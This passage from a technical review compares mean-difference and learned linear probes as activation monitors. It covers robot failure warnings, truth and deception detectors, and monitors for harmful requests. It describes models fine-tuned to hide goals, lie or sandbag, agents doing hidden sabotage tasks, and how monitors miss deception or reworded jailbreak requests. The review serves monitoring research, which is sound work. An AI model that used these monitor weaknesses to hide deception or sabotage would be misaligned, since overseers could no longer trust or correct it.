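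A direction can transfer poorly even when the new data are easy to classify. Ying and colleagues estimated that the best possible SNR was above 20 on every dataset, which would mean near-perfect separation. These estimates are surely too high for the smaller datasets, where a covariance matrix with thousands of rows is estimated from a few hundred examples. Rosenfeld and colleagues found firmer evidence with image classifiers. They fine-tuned a network on some sources of images, froze it, and fitted a new linear classifier with additional examples from the test source. Accuracy on other images from that source was roughly 10 to 15 percentage points higher than with the best existing methods, and usually about as high as when the whole network had trained on the source. The network's activations already contained the necessary information, but the original classifiers had used the wrong direction.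 Refitting the classifier did not work well for networks that had not been fine-tuned.

### A comparison on a robot

*Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift* (Mahato and Ren, 2026) compares the mean difference with logistic regression when a robot's camera images change. OpenVLA is a 7-billion-parameter model that turns images and a written instruction into a robot's movements. Mahato and Ren ran it 20 times on each of five simulated tasks and recorded an activation at every step. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle lowered the model's success rate from 57% to 17%.

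They built both monitors from runs with the rectangle and tested how well each ranked the steps just before a failure above other steps. They then applied the same monitors to runs in which the image was displaced instead. The table shows the AUROCs at layer 16.

| Test data | Mean difference | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Black rectangle, failed runs | 0.654 | 0.972 |
| Displaced image, failed runs | 0.635 | 0.689 |
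| Displaced image, all runs | 0.731 | 0.725 |

When the disturbance changed, the score for logistic regression fell by 0.283 and the score for the mean difference fell by 0.019, much as in the example with changing correlations. Logistic regression still scored higher on the failed runs. A third disturbance, a change of colours, caused no failures, so it could not test either monitor.

The score of 0.972 is probably far too high. The test runs with the rectangle used the same tasks, starting positions and random seed as the training runs, so some may have been almost exact repeats. Part of the drop to 0.689 may therefore come from losing this overlap rather than from the change of disturbance.

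The comparison is also unfair to the mean difference. Mahato and Ren computed it from the average activations of failed and successful runs, but trained logistic regression to distinguish steps close to a failure from steps far from one. The main test ranks steps within failed runs, which matches how logistic regression was trained. When the test also includes successful runs, which is closer to what the mean difference represents, the two monitors perform equally well. At least some of the original gap seems to come from the choice of training labels.

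Other problems affect both monitors. The training labels for logistic regression counted the last 20 steps before a failure, while the test counted the last 15. Simple rules, such as whether the robot had stopped making progress, determined when a failure occurred, and nobody checked the times by hand. All the runs used one random seed, and the results have no confidence intervals.

Neither monitor was ready for use. Mahato and Ren set each threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from runs with undisturbed images. On those same runs, the layer-16 logistic probe still averaged 3.3 separate warnings per run, and the mean difference averaged 5.2.

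## Monitors for truth and deception

Much of the mean difference's reputation comes from experiments in 2023 and 2024 that tested true and false statements on models that are now well out of date. Later research on deception has used larger models and harder tests, but mostly with learned probes, so most direct comparisons of the two methods still come from the older experiments.

### The early case for the mean difference

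Marks and Tegmark proposed the mean difference as a truth monitor in 2023, arguing that logistic regression can miss the direction in which a model represents truth. In a simple example, true statements have an average activation of $(1, 0)$, false ones have an average of $(-1, 0)$, and an unrelated feature either adds $(1.8, 2.4)$ to each statement's activation or subtracts it. The mean difference is $(2, 0)$, which is the direction of truth. Logistic regression without a penalty converges to the maximum-margin direction, which is $(4, -3)$ here because projecting onto it cancels the unrelated feature.

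For these data, though, the tilted direction is the better monitor. It ranks every true statement above every false one, while the mean difference has an AUROC of 0.75. If the unrelated feature instead affects only the second number in the new data, raising or lowering it by 3, the mean difference ranks the statements perfectly and the tilted direction scores 0.75. So finding the direction of truth helps a monitor only if the other features vary differently in the new data than in the training data. Consistent with this, Marks and Tegmark use Fisher's discriminant on data like the training set, and the plain mean difference only on other datasets.

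Their test statements were short and uncontroversially true or false, such as "The city of Zagreb is in Japan". They wrote roughly 1,500 statements about cities, 354 about Spanish words and 3,960 comparing numbers. They also made versions of the first two sets with "not" added. For each statement, they recorded the last token's activation in LLaMA-13B.

The directions from these datasets often disagreed. The true–false direction for city statements was roughly perpendicular to the one for negated city statements, and the directions for "larger than" and "smaller than" were nearly opposite. Marks and Tegmark's preferred explanation is that the activations also represent something that goes with truth in some datasets and with falsehood in others. A city and its own country are closely associated, for instance, and naming them together makes a plain statement true but a negated one false. Suppose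 the classes differ by $t$ along the truth direction and by $a$ along a perpendicular association direction. Adding "not" reverses the sign of $a$, so the cosine similarity between the two mean differences is

$$\frac{t^2 - a^2}{t^2 + a^2} .$$

This is 0 when truth and association are equally strong, and close to −1 when association is much stronger. If the builder pools both datasets in equal numbers, the association parts cancel, leaving only the truth part.

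When trained on city statements both with and without "not", the mean difference averaged 86% accuracy across the datasets, logistic regression 73%, and a method that uses no labels 84%. It isn't clear why logistic regression did so much worse, since the pooled data also contained the counterexamples it needed to discount association. In other cases the method hardly mattered; for example, every method reached at least 95% on Spanish words after training only on comparisons of numbers.

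The 13-point lead did not hold in the final version of the paper, from 2024, which covers three Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and claims only that the mean difference generalises as well as other methods. Anyone who cites the paper as evidence of better transfer is relying on a claim from the first version.

The methods may have performed similarly because truth was one of the largest sources of variation in these datasets. When Marks and Tegmark removed the few directions with the most variance, logistic regression could find almost no information about truth in what was left. Friedman's simulations showed that ignoring the covariance does little harm when the class averages differ mainly in high-variance directions. Truth is bound to account for much of the variance in statements built from a fixed template, because little else changes. Real text varies in more ways.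 The hallucination datasets that Lee and colleagues used covered a wide range of subjects, and the mean difference performed much worse than the other methods on them.

### Models trained to err on cue

The first version of the study by Mallen and colleagues, also from 2023, found a clearer advantage for the mean difference. Its only task was checking whether a sum was correct, and its eight models were trained to make errors when "Bob" was in the prompt. When fitted on easy sums with "Alice" in the prompt and tested on hard sums with "Bob", the mean difference reached an AUROC of 0.81 and logistic regression about 0.75.

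In the later version, with 12 datasets, the best method was logistic regression on pairs of activations that Mallen and colleagues call contrast pairs. On their scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.89 when the Alice and Bob questions were equally hard and 0.75 when the test questions were harder.

The early result held up on addition, the task that produced it. In the later version, the mean difference still beat logistic regression on that task, by 0.87 to 0.74 with single activations and by 0.87 to 0.81 with contrast pairs. The new tasks changed the overall ranking. In the easy-to-hard test with single activations, excluding the two datasets with noisy values, the mean difference did better on all five arithmetic tasks, though by only 0.01 on multiplication. Logistic regression did better on the other four tasks, which cover the hemisphere a city is in, science facts, the sentiment of reviews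 and whether one sentence implies another.

The table gives simple averages of their scores for the two groups of tasks.

| Tasks | Test questions | Mean difference | Logistic regression | Mean difference, contrast pairs | Logistic regression, contrast pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Same difficulty | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Arithmetic | Harder | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.79 | 0.73 |
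| Other | Same difficulty | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| Other | Harder | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.78 |

On arithmetic, the mean-difference method and logistic regression perform about equally on easy questions, but logistic regression's performance drops more on harder ones. The harder questions use larger numbers, so correlations that help on short sums may not hold for long ones. On the other tasks, logistic regression does better at both levels of difficulty. These prompts contain varied text, which gives a fitted probe more noise to cancel, and the harder questions may not change that noise much. This explanation fits the theory, but nobody has measured the covariance matrices to check it.

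Two details of the design could also have affected the arithmetic result. Training only on the easiest quarter of questions can leave fewer examples, which tends to hurt a fitted probe more than a mean-difference direction. Mallen and colleagues also used a penalty of 0.001 for every logistic regression. By the approximation in the second section, this shrinks the weights only lightly unless the activations have very small variances. A heavier penalty might have eliminated the difference between the two methods.

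The choice of layer also mattered. In the middle layers, probes fitted to Alice's correct answers usually still gave correct answers when Bob was in the prompt. In later layers, they often switched to predicting Bob's mistakes, which the model was about to write. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer at which a probe had at least 95% of its best above-chance performance on Alice's questions. This rule requires no labels from the untrustworthy context. In the first version, the mean difference varied least from model to model among the methods that use labels, but like the others it needed a careful choice of layer.

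### A comparison across 18 datasets

*How well do truth probes generalise?* (2024) uses a much wider range of data. It compares eight ways of choosing a direction on 18 datasets and ten layers of Llama-2-13b-chat, about 1,500 probes in total. The datasets include simple factual statements, multiple-choice exams, film reviews and news articles sorted by topic. Each probe was trained on 400 questions. A probe's score on another dataset was its accuracy there divided by the accuracy of the best probe trained on that dataset, capped at 100%.

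The best of the 1,500 candidate probes was a mean difference trained on questions about the category of encyclopedia entries. It recovered 92.8% of the accuracy on average, but with so many candidates, its success may be due as much to its dataset and layer as to its method. Each method's average is more informative, and most of these averages were close together. Methods that use labels did somewhat better than those that don't.

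The scale may also hide real differences. Guessing on a two-choice question recovers 50% of the best probe's accuracy if that probe is perfect, but 83% if it is right only 60% of the time. A score above 80%, which 36% of the probes in the middle and later layers achieved, can therefore mean different things on different datasets.

Fisher's discriminant transferred much worse than any other method. It worked well on data like its training set, so a poor estimate of the covariance can't be the whole explanation. Marks reported the same pattern in the comments, with Fisher's direction doing better than the mean difference on familiar data and worse on new data. A change in correlations would produce this pattern. However, the post's implementation uses a standard software routine that applies no shrinkage by default, and 400 questions are far fewer than the 5,120 numbers in each activation.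 A version with shrinkage might have transferred much better.

### Causal effect and monitoring

The mean difference has a clearer advantage when researchers edit activations. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-13B a list of statements about Spanish words, each labelled true or false, followed by an unlabelled one. They added a multiple of a candidate direction to the activations at the end of the last statement and measured how far the model's answer moved towards the wrong label. The table shows the probability of the wrong label minus the probability of the right one, for the multiple that worked best.

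| Direction added | False statements | True statements |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.45 | −0.55 |
| Logistic regression, city statements | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| Mean difference, city statements | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Logistic regression, with negations | 0.39 | 0.18 |
| Mean difference, with negations | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| Mean difference, likely and unlikely text | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The difference between the methods is very large for true statements but tiny for false ones, where a direction that separates likely from unlikely text, without using truth labels, did as well as logistic regression on city statements. In the final version of the paper, the mean difference had the stronger effect in seven of eight conditions.

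Mallen and colleagues found something similar when they reflected each activation to the opposite side of its average along a chosen direction. Reflecting along the mean difference changed the models' answers more than reflecting along the directions from logistic regression or Fisher's discriminant. They suggest this may help explain why the mean difference works better on new data. The idea comes from causal inference, where a predictor based on the causes of an outcome often keeps working after a change in conditions, even when a predictor based only on correlates fails. If a model uses the same feature in every context to determine what is true, a monitor that reads that feature should also work in every context.

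There are good reasons to doubt that this carries over to monitors. Suppose that the model computes truth as $\beta^\top x$. Moving an activation by one unit along $w$ then changes the model's reading by

$$\frac{\beta^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert} ,$$

while the quality of $w$ as a monitor is its SNR, $w^\top\delta'/\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma'w}$. The first expression doesn't contain the covariance and the second doesn't contain $\beta$. Take the two-number example from the first section, in which the numbers have a correlation of 0.8, and let the model use only the first number. An edit along the mean difference has an effect of 1, and an edit along Fisher's direction has an effect of 0.78. Yet the mean difference has an AUROC of 0.92 on these data and Fisher's direction has 0.99. The more causal direction is the worse monitor, because its score includes noise that doesn't matter for an edit.

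A lie detector can also fail because the direction with the most influence on a model's answer may represent only the answer the model is about to give, which is wrong in exactly the cases the detector should catch. Mallen and colleagues' results hint at this, since their edits had relatively little effect in the middle layers, where the mean difference was most robust. They offer another explanation, that the model processes edited activations poorly and the errors build up over the remaining layers.

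If adding a direction changes a model's output, that is only weak evidence that the model uses the direction, because a large enough addition can change the output even if the direction plays no part in normal processing. A stricter test is to remove the direction, by subtracting each activation's component along it, and see whether the behaviour stops. In informal experiments from 2026 on small open models, removing the mean difference reduced sycophancy in a Llama 3 model while removing the logistic regression direction had no effect, but in a Gemma 2 model only removing the logistic regression direction reduced refusal. Both directions detected the behaviour well in both cases. Causal tests are useful for choosing a direction to edit with, but for choosing a monitor it makes more sense to measure transfer directly. On Marks and Tegmark's final datasets, the methods transferred about equally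 despite their different causal effects.

### Deception probes and their transfer

True and false statements are a limited substitute for deception, because deception requires the model to say something that it represents as false. The usual reference point is a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published in 2025. They paired each of a set of simple facts with two system prompts, one encouraging honesty and the other deception, and trained a linear classifier to distinguish the resulting activations. To score a response, the probe averages its scores over all the response's tokens.

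Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that the probe caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-alarm rate. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work at the UK AI Security Institute and found a discrepancy in the code that sets the threshold. After they corrected it, the catch rate fell to 73.2%, but the probe's ranking of responses was unaffected. These figures are for a learned probe and don't measure how well a mean-difference direction would have performed.

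Such probes can rank responses very badly on a different kind of deception. Informal tests from August 2026 used Apollo's datasets of role-playing, insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately poor performance) on five open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. Logistic regression had an average AUROC of about 0.9 on held-out examples from the dataset it was trained on, and about 0.47 on the other two. Every probe trained on role-playing tended to rank deceptive sandbagging responses below honest ones. The sandbagging responses are multiple-choice answers and the role-playing ones are free dialogue, so the probes may have picked up features of style or format. The tests did not include a mean-difference monitor, which could also have reversed the ranking if the same features dominated the difference between the class averages.

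Limiting which directions a probe can use can improve transfer. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) restricts probes to a small set of principal components, the axes along which the training activations vary independently. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, these probes performed almost as well on three unfamiliar deception datasets as probes trained on the test data.

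Finding the right components without labels from the new data is harder. The paper does this by showing another language model the texts that score highest and lowest on each component and asking it whether the contrast looks like a form of deception that would carry over. For insider trading, using only the best-rated components closed 78% of the gap between an ordinary probe and one trained on the test data, but for sandbagging it closed only 25%. The components that the ordinary probes relied on most seemed to represent surface features of the training texts.

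In the notation of the second section, an unpenalised least-squares probe restricted in this way has a weight roughly proportional to $g_i/\ell_i$ on each chosen axis and zero on all the others. Shrinkage also reduces the weight on some axes, but based on their variance, so it can't remove a confounder that causes a lot of variation and may suppress a useful axis with little variance. Choosing axes by what they represent avoids both problems if the ratings are right.

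A builder could restrict a mean difference to the same axes, keeping $g_i$ on those axes and discarding the rest. If the discarded axes cause most of the harm in transfer, the two methods might then perform about equally. The reported results don't test this, so they support choosing axes carefully but don't favour either way of setting the weights on them.

### Deciding what counts as a lie

A larger difficulty for deception monitors is knowing which responses are deceptive. Smith and Chughtai (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector*, argue that these monitors are hard to evaluate mainly because there are few clear examples of honest and deceptive behaviour, especially of the strategic deception that would be most dangerous. A model told to play a character may not represent its words as false. Similarly, a model fine-tuned to say that the sky is green may have come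 to believe it, or may produce the sentence automatically.

Cooney and colleagues found limited evidence that seven families of models, which other researchers had fine-tuned to hide something, held the beliefs they supposedly lied about. A monitor may therefore do poorly on such models because the labels are wrong. Good results are just as hard to interpret, because the monitor may have detected some other difference between the two groups.

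Wrong labels in the training data also affect the methods differently. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the responses labelled as lies are sincere and otherwise resemble the honest ones. The average of the "lie" class then moves towards the honest average, and the mean difference shrinks from $\delta$ to $(1-\varepsilon)\delta$ without changing direction. Given enough data, Fisher's direction also stays the same, because the mislabelled examples add variance only along $\delta$. Logistic regression with a weak penalty is more vulnerable. With thousands of weights and few examples, it can fit the mislabelled responses individually, and these initially produce the largest losses. A strong penalty reduces this overfitting. If the mislabelled responses share another feature, such as role-play, that feature confounds every method.

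To get better labels, Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models with hidden beliefs that show up in their written reasoning. One believes the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. It uses feminine word endings when translating a sentence into French, although it wasn't trained on that task. Models of this type built on Qwen 3.6 27B acted on their belief in 78% of such indirect tests, and the Qwen 3.5 versions did so in 60%.

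They then tested several detectors on these models and on models that had only been told or given an incentive to lie. Two use activations: an Apollo-type probe, and a new probe that uses the activation at the model's yes-or-no answer to "did you lie?" A third uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses classified as honest, so 0.5 is chance.

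| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo-type probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

On trained lies, the Apollo-type probe has the same AUROC as the "did you lie?" probe, although its balanced accuracy makes it look useless. With Gaussian scores, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68 at the best threshold. Much of the probe's failure therefore seems to come from a threshold that no longer suited the scores, though this comparison of medians is only approximate.

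The detectors also seem to have failed for different reasons. When Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary model written instructions to hide the user's gender, with no fine-tuning, the Apollo-type probe's balanced accuracy was still close to chance, so it apparently generalises poorly to this kind of secret. The "did you lie?" probe reached 0.85 on the same test, so fine-tuning probably caused its decline on the fine-tuned models. A separate language model that read the reasoning did best on those models, at 0.82, but the study had kept only cases in which the reasoning revealed the model's belief.

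For each detector, where applicable, Cooney and colleagues searched over layers and three classifiers (a mean difference, logistic regression and a small neural network). They reported scores for the combination that did best on prompted lies, so the decline on trained lies is not evidence against any particular classifier. Choosing the combination this way may even have made transfer worse, because a method that does slightly better on prompted lies can do much worse on trained ones.

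### Larger and more varied training data

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), who work with the research organisation FAR.AI, used far more data in *Telling FIBS* and reached more optimistic conclusions. They trained their probes on statements that contradict something earlier in the same conversation, so a reader can tell from the text alone whether a statement is false. Their dataset, FIBS, has 163,016 conversations from 28 sources, and they estimate that about 0.74% of the labels are wrong. The probes target falsehoods rather than deception in general, and a model can conceal a great deal without asserting anything false, as Anthropic pointed out in a 2026 post.

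Hollinsworth and colleagues compared four types of probe. One averages logistic regressions from several layers, another averages small neural networks, and the other two combine information from many layers and tokens. The main test involved AI agents doing tasks on a computer, some of which also had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. After each step, the researchers added a question about whether the agent had done anything the user hadn't asked for. They scored the activations once with the answer "Yes." and once with "No.", and subtracted one score from the other.

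For a linear score, this gives

$$w^\top x_{\text{yes}} - w^\top x_{\text{no}} = w^\top(x_{\text{yes}} - x_{\text{no}}) ,$$

so anything that the conversation adds equally to both activations cancels out. Unlike matched training pairs, this method removes shared features from the score itself, which should help a mean-difference monitor in particular, because it has no other way to cancel noise.

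The best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, a set of sabotage tests, compared with 0.977 for the best language model that read only the text of the agent's actions. On a second set, BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The differences were larger at a 1% false-alarm rate, where the best probe on the largest Qwen model flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the steps after sabotage began than a monitor using the language model Kimi K3. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on the test data, which a builder could not do in practice.

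Performance was still improving when the training set reached its full size of 153,000 examples. Most of the comparisons between the mean difference and learned probes used no more than a few thousand. A dataset this large and varied should favour learned probes, because its size reduces estimation error and its 28 sources provide many counterexamples to any one confounder.

However, all four probes are learned, so their results can't confirm that prediction. They do show that complexity isn't always necessary, since the four types were within 0.05 AUROC of each other on most of the larger models. Kimi K3 was an exception, with 0.89 for the averaged logistic regressions and 0.98 for each of the two probes that combine layers and tokens.

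Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested for hidden beliefs in eight models, including seven from Cooney and colleagues. They compared a model's false denials of a goal it had with its true denials of goals it didn't have. Their most complex probe had a median AUROC of 0.908, well above the 0.75 for Cooney and colleagues' probes on a larger set of models. The new probes had far more training data, read several layers and used the difference between the two answers, and it isn't clear which of these mattered most. The probes may also have added very little, because the models' own probabilities for "Yes" and "No" when asked whether they had told the truth gave a median AUROC of 0.913 without a probe.

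One of the eight models had different beliefs in different contexts. For business customers, its training made it steer questions about computer chips towards a fictional company and deny doing so. For users of the free service, it behaved like the original model. The probe separated true and false denials almost perfectly in the business setting, with an AUROC of 0.997. In the free setting, its AUROC was 0.75, and it caught only 2% of the supposed lies at a 2% false-alarm rate. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not "believe" in the hidden goal in the free setting, in which case its denials aren't lies and the probe is correct not to flag them. Even so, a developer who tested only the free version would have missed the goal.

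## Monitors for harmful requests

A monitor for harmful requests reads a model's activations on a user's prompt, before the model responds. Harmful requests are easier to label than deception, because people can usually judge a request from its text. But chat models refuse most openly harmful requests, so the activations also contain information about the coming refusal. A monitor that detects only the refusal does well on ordinary test prompts but misses the harmful requests that the model is about to answer, which are the most important ones to catch.

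### Latent Guard

One possible solution is to read the activations before the refusal has formed. Chat software adds a few fixed tokens after the user's last word to mark where the reply begins. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last of these added tokens. At each position, they averaged the activations for harmful requests that the model refused and, separately, for harmless requests that it answered.

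At the end of the instruction, activations for harmful requests that the model answered tended to be closer to the harmful average, and activations for harmless requests that it refused were closer to the harmless average. Just before the reply, the pattern reversed, and the activations grouped by whether the model was about to answer or refuse.

Latent Guard, the monitor that Zhao and colleagues built on this finding, reads the end of the instruction. Let $x_\ell$ be the activation there at layer $\ell$, and let $\mu_{1,\ell}$ and $\mu_{0,\ell}$ be the harmful and harmless averages. For a model with $L$ layers, plus the input embedding as layer 0, the score is

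$$\frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{\ell=0}^{L}\Big[\cos(x_\ell,\mu_{1,\ell})-\cos(x_\ell,\mu_{0,\ell})\Big] .$$

Latent Guard flags a request if its score is zero or higher, which means that the request's activations point at least as much towards the harmful averages as towards the harmless ones.

This is very close to a mean-difference monitor. At a single layer, the term in brackets equals

$$\frac{x^\top}{\lVert x\rVert}\left(\frac{\mu_1}{\lVert\mu_1\rVert}-\frac{\mu_0}{\lVert\mu_0\rVert}\right),$$

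so if the two averages have the same length, it is the mean-difference score divided by the length of the activation and the length of the averages. Latent Guard then gives every layer the same weight. Like the mean difference, it makes no use of the within-class covariance.

Zhao and colleagues report that, on the model Qwen2, Latent Guard correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model that Meta trained to recognise unsafe text. Fine-tuning models to accept harmful instructions had little effect on the harm signal. But every prompt in the persuasion test was harmful, so those percentages don't measure false alarms.

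According to a post about *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, the harm direction may vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent. If so, averaging all harmful requests together mixes several directions, and the quality of the result depends on the mix of categories in the training data.

### Testing on reworded requests

Mishra and colleagues (a different group from the Mishra team behind the medical experiments) tested Latent Guard and its alternatives much more thoroughly. They used 15 open models from Meta, Alibaba, Google and AI2, with up to 32 billion parameters. Each of their 38 "readers" combines a scoring method, a training set and one of the two token positions.

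The original Latent Guard recipe uses 100 harmful requests that the model refused and 100 harmless ones that it answered. Mishra and colleagues also built more varied sets, with 100, 500 and 2,000 examples per class. These include harmful requests that don't sound harmful and harmless ones that do, regardless of how the model responds to them.

Ordinary test prompts can't distinguish the methods. On held-out requests from the same sources as the training data, every activation monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998, and even a classifier based on word counts reached 0.96 to 0.98. The main test therefore uses 2,248 reworded requests:

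- 662 harmful requests in a different style, such as slang, dialect or technical language
- 750 harmful requests with a persuasive justification
- 300 harmful requests in jailbreak form, meaning that the wording is designed to get around a model's safety training
- 300 harmless requests in the same jailbreak form
- 236 harmless requests with one or two violent- or criminal-sounding words.

On this set, the median model refused 32% of the harmful requests and 4.5% of the harmless ones. Each monitor's threshold allows it to flag as many harmless requests as the model refused, so it improves on the model's refusals if it flags more than 32% of the harmful ones.

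Latent Guard caught only 23%. It did worse than the model's own refusals in 13 of the 15 models and clearly better in none. Its median AUROC was 0.62. Justifications lowered its AUROC by 0.10 to 0.37, depending on the model, and extra training data did not fix this.

### From the mean difference to learned weights

A learned probe did better than Latent Guard at the same token, but it differs in two ways. It reads one layer instead of averaging over all of them, and it fits its weights. To separate the effects of these differences, Mishra and colleagues fitted logistic regression with a penalty that pulls the weights towards the mean difference instead of towards zero. A very strong penalty gives the mean difference itself. They then weakened the penalty in steps, giving the examples more and more influence on the direction.

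The table shows the cosine similarity between the learned direction and the mean difference.

| Training data | End of the instruction | Just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original recipe, 100 per class | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| More varied set, 100 per class | 0.975 | 0.937 |
| More varied set, 2,000 per class | 0.32 | 0.21 |

On the original 200 examples, the two methods give nearly the same direction. With 2,000 examples per class, the two directions are 71° apart at the end of the instruction and 78° apart just before the reply. The variety of the data also matters, since the first two rows of the table use the same number of examples but give different results.

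At the end of the instruction, with 2,000 examples per class, Latent Guard had an AUROC of 0.65. Reading the mean difference at one layer raised this to 0.741, and replacing it with the learned direction raised it to 0.806. More than half of the improvement therefore came from changing how the monitor reads the layers. The learned weights added the other 0.065, which for Gaussian scores corresponds to an increase in SNR from 0.91 to 1.22.

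Sampling error in the class averages probably explains little of this. Latent Guard's AUROC rose only from 0.63 to 0.65 when the training set grew twentyfold, so its averages were already accurate enough. More likely, activations vary within each class in ways that a fitted direction can cancel, as in the hallucination experiments in the third section. If the single-layer mean difference uses standardised activations, as the probes do, it is already close to the naive Bayes rule, and the comparison may understate the benefit of correcting for variance.

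The learned probe's clearest advantage was on requests with a justification. With 2,000 examples per class, the justifications no longer lowered its AUROC.

Small training sets raise a different problem, because cross-validated AUROC may not distinguish between penalties. With 100 examples per class, every penalty that Mishra and colleagues tried had an AUROC of about 1. They broke ties by choosing the setting with the lowest cross-validated log-loss, which is the loss that logistic regression minimises, and then the weakest penalty if settings were still tied. Keeping the first of the tied settings would have selected the strongest penalty, and a strong penalty makes logistic regression learn almost the same direction as the mean difference. Mishra and colleagues measured a cosine similarity of 0.999 to 1.000 between the two.

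Just before the reply, the probe caught 40% of the harmful requests with the usual tie-breaking rule. Keeping the first tied setting instead raised this to 48%, the highest figure for any of the 38 readers. At the end of the instruction, the same change lowered the figure from 26% to 25%. A study that compares the two methods on 200 easy examples may therefore be comparing the mean difference with itself, depending on how its software breaks ties.

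### Classifiers that read only the text

A monitor on activations is worth building only if it detects something a simple text classifier would miss. Mishra and colleagues trained three simple text classifiers on the same examples as the probes. One, TF-IDF, uses the words and word pairs in a prompt and gives more weight to rare ones. The other two use sentence embeddings from a small separate model.

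The table shows results for monitors at the end of the instruction, trained on 2,000 examples per class, and for the text classifiers. The last two rows are independent systems that Mishra and colleagues used without training them. Jev is a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with a probability.

| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful requests caught |
|---|---|---|
| Latent Guard | 0.65 | 24% |
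| Latent Guard, standardised, later layers only | 0.70 | 30% |
| Logistic regression on activations | 0.809 | 32% |
| Small neural network on activations | 0.809 | 36% |
| TF-IDF | 0.75 | 24% |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 0.794 | 33% |
| Small neural network on embeddings | 0.811 | 35% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.811 | 40% |
| Jev | 0.90 | 67% |

The mean difference at one layer had an AUROC of 0.741, about the same as TF-IDF. The learned probes did about as well as the classifiers on sentence embeddings, although the large models whose activations they use presumably represent a request in far more detail. With 500 examples per class, the best activation monitor reached 0.77, compared with 0.80 for logistic regression on embeddings. On requests with a justification, however, the probe with 2,000 examples per class had an AUROC 0.11 higher than logistic regression on embeddings, and the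 advantage was clear in all 15 models.

The learned probes had a second advantage, but it came with many false positives. When only the harmless requests with alarming words determined the threshold, probes trained on 2,000 examples per class caught about 50 percentage points more harmful requests than the models refused. The embedding classifiers gained almost nothing. But at that threshold, the logistic regression probe flagged 59% of the harmless requests in jailbreak form, while the models refused 4%. The training data contained many harmless requests that sound alarming, so the probe could learn to discount alarming words, but it seems not to have learned to discount jailbreak wording.

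Zhao and colleagues found that Latent Guard beat Llama Guard 3 on persuasion, whereas Mishra and colleagues found that Llama Guard 3 had a higher AUROC in every model, including on requests with a justification. This apparent conflict is largely due to thresholds. Adding a justification barely changed how Llama Guard 3 ranked requests, but it moved their scores below the usual threshold. A test at that threshold would show Llama Guard 3 failing almost completely, because it flagged only 11% of the requests it had flagged in plain form once they had a justification.

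### More labels, worse results

Extra training data has opposite effects on the learned probe and the class averages when they are applied just before the reply. The table shows each monitor's gain over the model's refusals. A gain of 0.074 means that the monitor catches 7.4 percentage points more of the harmful requests than the model refuses. The gains and the figures for tracking of refusals, which I explain below, are medians across models.

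| Training data | Latent Guard: gain | Latent Guard: tracking of refusals | Logistic regression: gain | Logistic regression: tracking of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe, 100 per class | +0.074 | 0.42 | +0.074 | 0.35 |
| More varied set, 100 per class | +0.079 | 0.42 | +0.082 | 0.25 |
| More varied set, 500 per class | +0.084 | 0.42 | +0.032 | 0.18 |
| More varied set, 2,000 per class | +0.074 | 0.41 | −0.025 | 0.12 |

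With 2,000 examples per class, logistic regression did worse than the model's own refusals in seven models and better in one. A small neural network did even worse, with a gain of −0.083. Latent Guard's score kept its advantage throughout when moved to this position. With the original recipe, it caught 44% of the harmful requests, almost twice as many as at the end of the instruction.

Mishra and colleagues conclude that Latent Guard's score here measures how inclined the model is to refuse, not how harmful the request is. Their main evidence is the tracking measure in the table. To calculate it, they take two models, A and B, and keep only the requests that exactly one of them refused. They compute the AUROC of A's monitor for separating A's refusals from A's answers, and do the same for B. The measure is the sum of the two AUROCs minus 1.

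The measure can be well above 0 only if each monitor's score depends on its own model's decision, and a perfect match would give 1. If both monitors were the same text classifier, the measure would be 0. B answers every one of these requests that A refuses, so a classifier that predicted A's refusals with an AUROC of 0.7 would predict B's with 0.3. For comparison, the probability that a model's reply starts with a typical refusal word scores 0.49. Latent Guard scores 0.42 just before the reply, but only 0.05 at the end of the instruction.

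Monitors designed to detect refusal also did about as well as Latent Guard at this position, catching 40% to 45% of the harmful requests. One of them projects the activation onto the plain mean difference at a single layer. The share it caught differed from Latent Guard's by only 0.3 percentage points on the same requests.

A monitor that detects refusals can catch more than the replies counted as refusals, because Mishra and colleagues count a reply as a refusal only if it contains a phrase from a fixed list. Many replies fall between refusing and answering. An outside language model checked 135 replies to harmful requests that had been counted as answers under this rule, and only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial, sanitised or differently worded refusals. A continuous score can detect a tendency to refuse in these cases, which then count as successful detections.

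The monitor caught some real failures. Mishra and colleagues read the beginnings of 12 replies to harmful requests that Latent Guard flagged and the phrase list counted as answers. Three or four complied fully, which is too few to estimate a rate but suggests that the score isn't just a copy of the refusal decision.

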